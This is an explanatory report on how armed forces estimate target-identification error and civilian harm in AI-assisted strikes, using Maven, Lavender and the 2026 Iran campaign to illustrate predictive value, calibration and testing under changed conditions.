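# Predicting and assessing the effects of AI-enabled military strikes before they are authorised

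## What has to be known before a strike is authorised

A military strike is an attack with a bomb, missile, shell or armed drone on a chosen person, object or place. Before a commander authorises one, staff try to predict whether the target is what the intelligence describes, whether the weapon will hit it, and how much harm civilians will suffer. Some strikes now use artificial intelligence (AI), which gives staff more to predict. In an *algorithm-directed strike*, software finds or ranks the target, recommends the weapon or the aimpoint (the exact spot the weapon should hit), or guides the weapon to a target it selects. Much of this software consists of *AI decision-support systems*, which analyse data and offer recommendations to the people who decide.

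A weapon that hits its aimpoint exactly will still kill the wrong people if the targeting software mistook a clinic for a barracks. Armed forces have an established method for estimating civilian harm, but the staff who use it assume that the target is the right one. The chance that the software was wrong therefore has to be estimated separately.

### From nomination to approval

The United States has published its targeting procedure in some detail, and NATO uses a similar cycle. *Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) describes a process that begins when someone nominates a target, which might be a building, a radar or a person that performs a function for the adversary. Analysts then create an electronic folder that records what the target is, what it does and where a weapon might strike it. Once the folder meets the command's quality standard, the target joins a list of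 candidates.

Intelligence agencies may then *vet* the candidate, which means reviewing whether analysts have understood its function correctly. Vetting is the most direct check against wrong identification, but it is optional. The agencies could not review every candidate, so the commander requests vetting where the risk looks high that analysts have made a mistake or that the site has both civilian and military uses. The commander keeps the authority to attack even if the agencies' answer is unfavourable. *Validation* is required for every candidate. A board confirms that the target serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when and how troops may use force).

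The next step is *weaponeering*, in which planners choose a weapon and manner of attack that should produce the desired effect. They also use a standard procedure to estimate *collateral damage*, which is unintended harm to civilians or civilian objects from an attack on a lawful military target. The Joint Chiefs caution that each of these estimates holds only for a particular weapon, target and set of conditions, and that fairly small changes can invalidate it. The chance that the aircraft or missile will survive to reach the target is calculated separately.

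The joint force commander, who leads all the services taking part in an operation, receives a prioritised target list and either approves it, with or without changes, or rejects it. If the expected collateral damage exceeds the criteria for that theatre of war, the decision moves up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. At every level, the decision depends on more than casualty estimates.

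That is *deliberate* targeting, for which there is time to put the target into a plan. *Dynamic* targeting deals with targets that appear, or that staff identify, too late for the plan. Planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets too, so the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* warns against treating the distinction as one between fixed and mobile targets. In a dynamic strike, operators find the object, fix its position, track it, decide on an attack, engage and assess the result. They must make a *positive identification*, meaning reasonable certainty that the object is a legitimate military target, when they fix its position. Validation, weaponeering, the collateral estimate and the approval must all fit into the decision step, usually within the current 24-hour period. The Joint Chiefs hold dynamic strikes to the same general standards but accept that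 the target's folder may contain less information. The collateral estimate for a deliberate strike can become outdated between approval and impact.

### The legal duties behind the estimates

The clearest statement of the law behind these estimates is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has signed but not ratified it, though American doctrine also requires commanders to follow the law of war and proportionality.

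*Distinction* is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. *Precautions*, under Article 57, require those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and to call the attack off if it becomes apparent that they were wrong about the target or the harm. They must also take constant care to spare civilians. *Proportionality*, under Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii), prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

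In the proportionality rule, "expected" harm and "anticipated" advantage are both predictions. The law judges commanders on what they could reasonably know when they decided, so the quality of the prediction is part of the legal question. The duty of distinction requires an estimate of the probability that the target is what it seems, precautions require a comparison between ways of attacking it, and proportionality requires an estimate of the harm that remains after the precautions. Lawyers dispute how far numbers can help decide whether harm is "excessive", but a commander who has no idea how often the identification is wrong is poorly equipped to meet any of these duties.

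### Where an algorithm can enter

An AI model can help search for targets by scanning satellite images, drone video or intercepted signals. It marks objects that look military and may sort them by importance. The Maven Smart System, a US military platform from the data company Palantir, does this kind of work. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project, described it as a "Google Earth for war", a map with white dots that carry coordinates, elevation and a friend-or-foe label.

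A search model can mark a civilian object as military, or overlook a military one. Ranking can also mislead planners, who give their time and weapons to the targets near the top of the list even if those targets are ranked too high. The categories may also be too coarse for the distinctions the law requires. Manson recounts an early case in which Microsoft, one of Maven's suppliers, found finer classes too hard and settled for "people" and "vehicles", which cannot separate a fighter from a child. She adds that the algorithms have improved since. Outdated data can cause errors even when the model works correctly. If a database still lists a school as a barracks, software that relies on the entry will pass the mistake along more quickly.

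Later in the process, software can match the target with a weapon or propose the aimpoint. Maven evaluates the available assets and presents a commander with options, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Even when the target is right, the strike can be wrong because the coordinates are thirty metres off or the warhead is too large for the street. A missing option, such as using a smaller bomb or striking later, is harder to notice because the commander will not see it unless somebody asks for it.

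Software in the weapon can also choose the target after launch. If no operator has to confirm that choice, the weapon can hit the wrong target before anyone catches the error. Planners have to consider every place where the weapon might meet something that resembles its target, rather than the surroundings of one known point. Gary Corn, a former senior lawyer to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told CNN's Lyngaas that predictability and control were the biggest concerns with autonomous systems (*The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation. The Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times are stricter in practice and leave the final strike decision to an operator. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs one of them, said that automatic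 targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

### Accuracy, robustness and collateral effects

*Accuracy* is how often a system is right under stated conditions. For a strike, it covers both whether the software has labelled the object correctly and how close the weapon lands to the aimpoint. Labelling accuracy needs more than one number because a system can do well on one measure and badly on another. The share of flagged objects that are military matters most to civilians, while the share of military objects that the software flags matters most to the campaign.

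*Robustness* is how well that accuracy holds when conditions change, for example because of weather, camouflage, decoys, a different sensor or an unfamiliar city. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times cites, Maven's identifications were correct roughly 60 percent of the time overall and less than 30 percent of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts were correct 84 percent of the time. These figures are too old to describe the present system, but they give an idea of how much accuracy can drop. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Newsmax how Maven has performed in Iran.

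*Collateral effects* are the deaths, injuries and damage that a strike on a lawful target causes among nearby civilians and civilian objects, including later harm from, for example, the loss of a water supply.

A single invented strike shows how the quantities hang together. Software flags a building as an ammunition depot. In tests under similar conditions, 90 of every 100 buildings it flagged this way were depots. The staff expect one civilian casualty in the neighbouring house. If the building is in fact a workshop, it holds 20 civilians, and a hit will kill or injure all of them. Write *p* for the probability that it is a depot, *s* for the expected casualties nearby and *t* for the civilians inside if it is not. Assuming that the weapon hits, and that the neighbours are at the same risk either way:

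expected civilian casualties = *s* + (1 − *p*) × *t* = 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3

An estimate that assumes the identification is correct gives one casualty. The other two come from the chance of attacking a building that was never a lawful target, so they are not collateral damage in the strict sense.

If a dust storm blows in and the software is right only 70 times in 100 when it flags a building through dust, the same sum gives 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7, although the weapon and the street are unchanged. The expected military gain also falls. If the weapon misses one time in ten, the chance of destroying a real depot is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, in clear air and 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 percent, in dust. A miss may spare the people in the workshop, but it endangers anyone near the actual point of impact.

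This arithmetic makes the situation look better than it is, because it treats the estimates as independent. A single outdated satellite photograph can lead a model to mislabel a building and staff to miscount the civilians near it. Officials who described the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry to the Los Angeles Times said outdated intelligence was among the causes of the US strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026 (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026).

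### The Iran campaign of 2026

That strike fell on the first day of a joint American and Israeli campaign against Iran, the largest known use of AI in targeting by US forces. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026). Democracy Now! reported that the Trump administration's count had reached 11,000 by day 32. In September Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 after one month, which is hard to reconcile with 11,000 on day 32. Stanley's figure is more consistent with the administration's, since both work out to about 340 targets a day. None of these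 counts separates the targets that software proposed from those that analysts found themselves.

Maven started in 2017 as an experiment in searching drone footage and now draws on more than 150 data sources, by Manson's account. A senior Pentagon official said at the conference Harper covered that its users had doubled during the war, from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000. Maven has also contained Claude, Anthropic's large language model (software that processes and generates text). *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (A News, 2026) cites Washington Post sources who said that Maven and Claude together generated hundreds of possible targets during the preparations, gave exact coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. Military Times adds that Claude drafts a legal justification for each strike, but names no source. Officials have since spoken openly about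 Maven, but the evidence for Claude's role comes largely from anonymous accounts. Claude's future in Maven is doubtful because the administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products just before the bombing began and gave them six months to remove them.

US officials have consistently said that humans decide what to strike. In a March video message quoted in TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'*, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, confirmed that they use "a variety of advanced AI tools". He promised that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", as Lyngaas reported. No public evidence contradicts them. Even for Minab, the available reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the target on its own, as The New Indian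 Express notes in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026).

But the quality of a human decision depends on what the person knows and has time to question. *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, from Zee News, relays what people familiar with the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg. They said that before the campaign, Maven helped cut much of the staff work on target lists from hours to minutes. Staff had prepared many of the targets beforehand and can work in parallel, so dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets, which gives about a minute and a half each, doesn't show how much time each one got. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, gave a better guide, though a self-interested one, in a clip that Democracy Now! broadcast. He said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months,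 and that in this war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. That works out to at least fifty hours of work per target in 2003, assuming a forty-hour week, and under seven minutes in this war, even if that one person worked sixteen hours a day.

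## Estimating whether the algorithm has identified the right target

Seven minutes may be enough to check a nomination if nearly all nominations are right, but far too little if half are wrong. In the invented depot strike, the probability of a correct identification, *p*, was assumed to be 0.9. In a real operation, staff have to calculate it from the software's test results and an estimate of how common lawful targets are in the area the software searches. People tend to overlook this estimate, although it can matter more than the test results.

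### From test results to a single nomination

Testers run a classifier (software that sorts objects into categories) on images whose contents they already know. *Sensitivity* is the share of real targets that it flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of other objects that it flags by mistake. The commander needs the *positive predictive value*, also called *precision*, which is the share of flagged objects that are real targets.

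Suppose the software searches 10,000 objects, of which 100 are lawful targets, with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent. It flags 90 of the 100 targets and 99 of the other 9,900 objects:

predictive value = 90 / (90 + 99) = 48 percent

More than half of the nominations are wrong, even though the software classified 98.9 percent of the objects correctly. Overall accuracy is of very little use when targets are rare. Software that flagged nothing would be slightly more accurate here, at 99 percent, because only 1 percent of the objects are targets.

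The same software looks much better where targets are common. If 1,000 of the 10,000 objects are targets, it flags 900 of them and 90 others, and 91 percent of its nominations are right. If only 10 are targets, it flags 9 of them and about 99 others, and 8 percent are right. The general rule is easiest to write in odds:

odds that a flagged object is a target = odds before the search × (sensitivity / false-positive rate)

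In the first example, the odds before the search are 1 to 99. The flag multiplies them by 90, to roughly 0.9 to 1.

This arithmetic underlies an argument that American planners make about war at sea. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a podcast interview (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson explained that they expect to tolerate more algorithmic error in the Pacific than in a city, because commercial ships would have had time to leave and almost everything still in the area would be hostile. The argument holds if the ships have left, but that is also an intelligence estimate, and testing the software cannot check it. The proportion of real targets can also fall during a campaign, because strikes destroy the known targets and leave a smaller share of military objects among what remains. A larger share of the nominations is then wrong, even though the software hasn't changed.

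Small errors in the estimated false-positive rate matter as well. If the true rate is 2 percent instead of 1, the software raises 198 false alarms and the predictive value drops to 31 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, testers need to run the software on about 300 non-targets without a false alarm. Those objects also have to resemble the ones the software will classify in use, because a test on 300 pictures of empty fields would not show how often it mistakes delivery trucks on a crowded street for targets.

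### What a human reviewer adds

Suppose a person reviews the software's nominations before they reach the target list, keeping 95 percent of the true ones and rejecting 80 percent of the false ones. That leaves 85.5 real targets and 19.8 false alarms on average, so 81 percent of the approved nominations are right.

That result depends on the reviewer judging each nomination. The table shows what happens if the reviewer accepts some nominations without looking properly and judges the rest as before.

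| Flags the reviewer accepts unchecked | Real targets approved | False alarms approved | Share of approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5 | 19.8 | 81% |
| A quarter | 86.6 | 39.6 | 69% |
| Half | 87.8 | 59.4 | 60% |
| Nine in ten | 89.6 | 91.1 | 50% |
| All | 90.0 | 99.0 | 48% |

Even careful reviewers can agree with the software too often, because they are looking at the same image. The software's false alarms are the civilian objects that look most like targets, so a reviewer who rejects 80 percent of ordinary non-targets will probably reject a smaller share of these. Testers therefore have to measure reviewers on the software's own mistakes. They could, for example, insert known false alarms into the queue and count how many the reviewers approve.

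One American test suggests that combining AI with human analysts can work very well. In October 2021 Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led AI-enabled targeting at the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, described a trial in which analysts used algorithms to find where to look in satellite images. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the AI alone had a precision of 44 percent and humans alone about 85 percent, while the two together exceeded 95 percent. The work took about an hour instead of more than five. If the 95 percent is also a precision, and the analysts kept 95 percent of the true detections, they must have rejected about 96 percent of the false ones, far more than the reviewer in the table. But O'Callaghan's phrase was "capabilities to identify what to look for", which may not mean precision, and the published account doesn't give the number of objects or describe the terrain.

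Evidence from actual use is less reassuring. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on Maven, quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) adds that he could see little of why the machine had flagged each target. Fast approval isn't necessarily careless, since nearly every flag may be right on a front line full of tanks. But outsiders can't tell whether it is careless without knowing how often reviewers reject nominations, and how often they reject false ones. The Ploughshares Monitor's *AI targeting in Gaza and beyond* (2024) made the same complaint about Israeli systems. Experiments on over-reliance, which bear on the commander's decision, give some idea of what to expect.

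### Whether the software's confidence means anything

Predictive value is an average over many nominations, but a commander deciding on one building wants a probability for that building. Classifiers seem to provide this because they attach a score to each label, such as 0.9 for "ammunition depot". The score is *calibrated* if about 90 percent of the objects scored 0.9 are depots.

Testers check this by sorting predictions into bands by score, then comparing the average score in each band with the share of predictions that were right. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each band:

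expected calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |share rightᵦ − average scoreᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of predictions in band *b* and *N* is the total. A low expected calibration error can be misleading when targets are rare. In the example of 10,000 objects, suppose the 189 flagged objects have an average score of 0.88, although only 48 percent are targets, and the scores for everything else are perfect. The error is then 0.0189 × 0.40, or less than one percentage point. The software would pass most tests even though its scores for the objects that might be bombed are 40 points too high on average. Testers therefore need to report the gap for the nominations separately. They also need a large enough sample of nominations. If 90 out of 100 nominations in a test are right, the true share could plausibly be from 83 to 94 percent.

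A targeting model's confidence can be much higher than its accuracy. Military Times reports that in 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting model was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, while its confidence score was 90 percent. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

*Temperature scaling* is a common way to correct overconfident scores. A neural network produces a raw number for each label, then converts these numbers into scores that add up to one. Before this conversion, engineers divide the raw numbers by a constant, the temperature, which they choose so that the scores fit a separate set of labelled images. With two possible labels, a temperature of 2 turns a score of 0.9 into 0.75. The order of the labels stays the same, so temperature scaling reduces overconfidence without making the model any better at telling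 a depot from a workshop.

A model's calibration doesn't carry over to places where targets are rarer. Suppose engineers calibrate a model on images of which half show depots, so that a score of 0.9 means the odds that a building is a depot are 9 to 1. In a city where one building in a hundred is a depot, the prior odds are 99 times lower, so the same score means odds of 9 to 99, a probability of about 8 percent. Staff can correct for this if they know the share of depots in the city, and if depots and other buildings each look the same there as in the calibration images.

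### Error bounds on a single prediction

Other methods are meant to show how far to trust an individual label. *Measuring Classification Decision Certainty and Doubt* (Berenbeim, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by researchers from the US Army Cyber Institute, proposes two simple scores. *Certainty* is the gap between the probability of the chosen label and that of an alternative, and *doubt* is one divided by that gap. If a model gives 0.50 to "ammunition truck" and 0.45 to "water truck", certainty is 0.05 and doubt is 20. The scores give a useful warning of a close call, but they rely on the model's own probabilities, so the Air Force model, at 90 percent confidence, would have had a very low doubt score.

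*Conformal prediction* avoids part of this problem by using images whose correct labels are known. It replaces the single label with a list of plausible labels. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (Pourkamali-Anaraki, 2025) describes the procedure. A tester takes, for example, 99 labelled images that were not used in training. For each one, the tester subtracts the model's score for the correct label from 1, so that worse mistakes give larger numbers. To allow a 10 percent error rate, the tester sorts the 99 numbers and takes the 90th smallest. If that number is 0.7, the list for a new image contains every label with a score of at least 0.3. A building that scores 0.55 for depot, 0.35 for workshop and 0.10 for school gets the list "depot, workshop", so the analyst knows that the software has not narrowed the answer to one label.

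Over many images, at least 90 percent of the lists will contain the correct label. This holds even for a poor model, which will produce longer lists. But the guarantee covers all images together, so a list containing only "depot" does not mean that the building is 90 percent likely to be a depot. And if clinics make up 1 percent of buildings, the lists could omit "clinic" for every clinic and still meet the 90 percent target. Testers can fix that by setting a separate threshold for each type of object, provided they have enough labelled images of clinics.

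Pourkamali-Anaraki tested the method on drone footage from YouTube, using one frame per clip and seven kinds of scene, including floods, traffic collisions and ploughing. Three standard image models, adapted with limited labelled data, gave informative lists. Temperature scaling did not consistently shorten the lists. The result is encouraging for places where labelled images are scarce, but telling a rocket store from a garage is much harder than telling a flood from a ploughed field.

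Researchers have since extended the method from labels to positions. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives a list of possible classes for an object and puts intervals around the box a model draws around it. For a strike, such an interval could show whether the uncertainty in an object's location extends to a neighbouring house. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) uses similar tools to detect runways.

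All of these guarantees assume *exchangeability*, which roughly means that the calibration images and the new ones are so alike in origin that shuffling them together would make no difference. War breaks this assumption in several ways. The enemy hides vehicles or moves them into civilian garages to keep the software from detecting them. Frames from one drone flight may show the same truck a hundred times, so they contain far less information than frames of a hundred different trucks. Engineers also retrain the model, and somebody has to redo the calibration each time. Manson told Bateman that early in the Ukraine war engineers retrained Maven's algorithms overnight because the models weren't adapted to snow or tanks. Certain versions of conformal prediction tolerate some distribution shift (a difference between the data used for testing and the data in the field), but they generally need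 an assumption about the size or kind of shift.

### Recognising an object and establishing its status

So far "target" has meant something a tester can look up in an answer key, which is reasonable for a tank. But even when the software correctly recognises a person or a building, it may still be unclear whether an attack would be lawful.

A 2019 raid in Syria shows the difference between detecting a vehicle and establishing that it is the right target. As US special forces attacked the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the attack, drawing on Manson's book and on interviews that the survivor, Barakat, gave to the American broadcaster NPR. Barakat lost an arm, and his two friends died. He said they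 were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. In a test of vehicle detection, this would count as a success, and even as a case where the software outperformed human observers.

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, separates three stages at which a false positive can arise. Staff can be wrong about which kinds of people or objects are lawful targets (legal qualification), whether a particular person or object belongs to such a kind (classification), or whether they have found the right one (identification or location). Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage. If each stage were right 95 percent of the time and the errors were independent, all three would be right only 86 percent of the time. A vendor's test of image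 recognition covers at most part of this process.

Even better testing can't fully establish whether an algorithm has identified the right target, because the labels used to score it may be wrong. An analyst can label a truck from a clear photograph, but has to judge whether someone belongs to an armed group from intelligence about phone calls, contacts or movements. The test measures only how well the model agrees with the analysts. If one in ten of the people they labelled as fighters were not fighters, a model that reproduced their labels perfectly would score 100 percent and still be wrong about one in ten of the people it marked as fighters.

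A building's status can also change while its appearance stays much the same. According to an Amnesty International satellite analysis cited by Military Times, the school in Minab was inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had a website and was active on social media. Somebody had to compare the old entry with newer evidence to establish the school's status, and that comparison tests the records more than the algorithm.

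### The published figures for Maven and Lavender

The best-known accuracy figures for military AI are old, and they do not all measure the same thing. When Maven's first algorithms were deployed to Somalia at the end of 2017, more than half of their detections were wrong, according to Kraus's summary of Manson's book. That is a precision below 50 percent, similar to the 44 percent that O'Callaghan reported in 2021.

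The 2024 figures of roughly 60 percent for Maven and 84 percent for human analysts are harder to interpret. Military Times describes the first as the rate at which Maven can correctly identify objects, which sounds like sensitivity but could be predictive value, the share of its labels that were right. The two can differ widely. If sensitivity is 60 percent and one object in a hundred is a target, the predictive value is 38 percent at a false-positive rate of 1 percent and 86 percent at a rate of 0.1 percent. The published figures don't include the false-positive rate, so outsiders can't calculate the predictive value a commander would need. The 2021 and 2024 tests may also have used different objects and measures, so Maven's scores of 44 percent and 60 percent do not establish steady progress.

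The figures describe Maven's recognition models alone. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, distinguishes these models from the Maven Smart System, the platform where analysts see the models' labels and can confirm or reject them. The error rate after their review could be much lower than the models' rate, or about the same if analysts accept most of the labels.

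Lavender is the Israeli system that marks people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. +972 Magazine (2024) based its account on six Israeli intelligence officers, identified only by initials. Its report, *'Lavender'*, says the system made what officers regarded as errors in about 10 percent of cases and occasionally marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. That check would catch few errors among men. Nover's *Israel's lethal AI* notes that the army did not deny that Lavender exists.

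By the same reporting, Lavender marked 37,000 people. If "cases" means people it marked, about 3,700 of them were errors. If the system screened most of Gaza's population of roughly two million, those errors would amount to a false-positive rate of only about 0.2 percent, and someone could truthfully advertise the same system as more than 99 percent accurate on civilians. Defense One (2024) reported researchers' warning about this use: pattern-finding models suit tasks where a false positive does little harm, such as compiling a marketing list, but in a search of a whole population one false positive can lead to an innocent person's death. The 10 percent also depends on what the officers counted as an error. If they counted a man with loose ties to Hamas as a correct result, the share of people whom the army could not lawfully attack was higher. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI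 in Gaza* found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

There is little newer evidence. CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, but it measures that improvement by productivity, with about 20 people matching a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Manson said in March 2026 that automatic target recognition aboard drones had not been successful, although the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Shabibi found no evidence in Somalia that Maven reduced civilian harm. That is a reason to doubt its advocates' claims, but casualty counts alone aren't enough to work out the software's error rate.

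The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency that analyses satellite and aerial imagery, has a programme for accrediting models. When the pilot began, the agency's director said it would evaluate how developers build and test a model (Via Satellite (2024)). By 2026 the agency was inviting companies to a 90-day validation, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. Accreditation is worthwhile because a bad test gives a bad estimate. But it cannot give the predictive value for a particular city in a particular week, because that depends on what is in the city at the time.

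### Whether the tests cover protected emblems

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark medical staff, vehicles and buildings that the Geneva Conventions protect. Their fixed shapes and legal meaning should make them among the easier civilian signs for software to learn. But Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* claims that the Pentagon does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise humanitarian workers, and has no clear standard for measuring whether they do. It concludes that current test procedures do not check for the emblems.

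The claim about requirements concerns policy, which outsiders can at least partly check. The article is more tentative about the models, saying that emblems "appear to be absent" from their training data, most of which is secret. Its examples are weaker still. It raises the possibility that algorithms mistook water jugs for explosives before the drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed ten civilians. Kraus writes that the strike took place without Maven's assistance and that one member of the Maven team even argued the software would have saved those lives, but neither Kraus nor the article gives a test result.

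The proposed remedy is a set of pass/fail tests that an algorithm fails if it recommends a strike when a protected emblem is present. Commanders would also have to confirm before deployment that the system had been validated for local aid groups and civilian conditions. Just Security concedes that an enemy could misuse the emblems but points out that this would not remove the duty to protect civilians.

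Such a test would cost much less than a programme to establish the status of every building, and it would give a clear result. Its designers would still have to decide how many images the algorithm must identify correctly to pass, from which angles and at what resolution, because an emblem on an ambulance door may be invisible from above. The test would also miss much of what needs protection, because many aid groups use their own logos and ordinary schools have no emblem.

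A Lawfare article published after the Minab strike instead placed the main fault in the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, whether or not AI is part of it, and argued that the military already has the tools to use AI responsibly. The article was not a reply to the emblem proposal, and the two positions are compatible. An emblem test could stop software from nominating a marked hospital, but only a better selection process would catch an unmarked school that an old database still lists as military.

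## Testing whether performance holds in the conditions of the strike

A test for protected emblems, like every identification test, measures how well the software did on one set of images. The strike may happen in a different place or in different weather, and the enemy may be trying to fool the software. Such a difference between test and strike conditions is called a *distribution shift*, and it can make the software much less accurate in the strike than it was in the test.

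Average accuracy can be much higher than accuracy in the conditions of a particular strike. Suppose testers check 1,000 buildings that the software flagged as depots, 900 seen in clear air and 100 through dust. The software was right about 830 of the first group and 70 of the second, or 90 percent overall. A commander who plans to strike during a dust storm needs the 70 percent figure. If staff expect dust on half the days of a campaign, they can reweight the two results and get about 81 percent. But if none of the test images contained dust, staff can't estimate accuracy in dust by reweighting.

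Many other changes can have this effect. Snow blurs the outlines of vehicles, and summer leaves hide them. A model trained on photographs taken from straight above may do badly on a drone's slanted view. Camouflage mostly makes software miss real targets, while decoys make it flag things that aren't targets. Jamming can cut off a sensor feed or navigation signal, leaving the software with an old picture or a wrong position. Maven's drop to below 30 percent in bad weather suggests how much weather alone can reduce performance. Enemy countermeasures are harder to test for than weather, because the enemy looks for conditions in which the software fails. If engineers update the software after the test, the score applies only to the earlier version.

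The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, accepts that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Its reasons include unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and models too opaque to inspect. The guidebook warns that these problems, along with frequent software changes, undermine attempts to generalise from particular tests. A web page from the same office, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, describes the methods and tools as "still emerging". Testers can still learn a good deal if they keep track of which conditions each result covers.

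### Choosing the conditions

Before testing begins, someone has to write down the conditions in which the force may use the software. For the depot software these might be daylight, clear air or light dust, a camera at least 45 degrees above the horizon, and two named provinces. Broader conditions make the software more useful to a commander in a hurry but require more testing. Limiting use to daylight, for example, reduces the testing but leaves staff to do the analysis manually every night. The guidebook recommends involving testers early, while developers and users are still working out how the force will use the system.

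Testers then choose which combinations of conditions to try. Four kinds of weather, three sensor angles, three degrees of concealment, three kinds of terrain, day or night, and decoys or no decoys make 432 combinations. Few programmes could test them all properly. Software engineers often use *pairwise coverage* instead, in which every value of each condition appears at least once with every value of every other condition. That takes at least 12 combinations here, because weather and sensor angle alone make 12 pairs, and a well-designed set needs only a few more.

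Testing every pair of conditions can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as dust, darkness and a low sensor angle. A sensible compromise is to test the pairs across the whole permitted range, then devote most of the trials to the combinations that staff expect to meet and those where a mistake would kill the most people.

### How many trials are enough

The calculation that gave 300 non-targets for a false-positive rate below 1 percent applies to any kind of failure. If the software fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers look for the *n* that brings this chance down to 5 percent:

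*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

For a failure rate of 1 percent, *n* is 299. If none of these trials fails, the true rate may be much lower than 1 percent, but the trials are too few to establish that. If one fails, the test needs considerably more trials, as the table shows.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails | Failures at that rate with 1,000 strikes a day |
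|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 60 | about 95 | 50 a day |
| 1% | about 300 | about 470 | 10 a day |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | 1 a day |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | 1 every ten days |

The last column roughly matches the pace of the first day in Iran. A failure rate of 1 percent, which sounds low for most software, would have meant about 130 failures over the campaign's 13,000 targets. Not every failure would kill a civilian, since a reviewer may catch it or the building may be empty.

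The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but repeated pictures of the same object are not. Suppose the 300 trials are ten photographs each of 30 buildings. Statisticians correct for the overlap by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of photographs per building and *r* is the correlation between results for the same building. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 trials count as about 55 independent ones, and a test with no failures rules out only failure rates above roughly 5 percent.

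Dividing the trials among conditions also weakens the result. If testers spread 300 trials evenly over 12 combinations of conditions, each combination gets 25. Even if none of those 25 trials fails, the failure rate in that combination could still be as high as 11 percent. A total of 300 trials without a failure is therefore weak evidence about any one combination, such as dust at night.

### Real images, simulations and test ranges

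The cheapest trials use real images that the engineers held back from training. The most important choice is how to divide the images between the training and test sets. If testers pick them at random, photographs of the same street on the same morning can end up in both sets, and the score will be too high. Holding back whole cities and whole months gives a lower, more realistic score. However, few labelled images of a future battlefield exist before the war starts.

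Simulation fills some of these gaps. Engineers can render the same vehicle in snow, at dusk and from forty angles overnight. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025), a presentation from the Institute for Defense Analyses, lists such *synthetic data* among the guidebook's topics. But a rendered picture may lack the sensor noise, heat shimmer and roadside clutter of a real one, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

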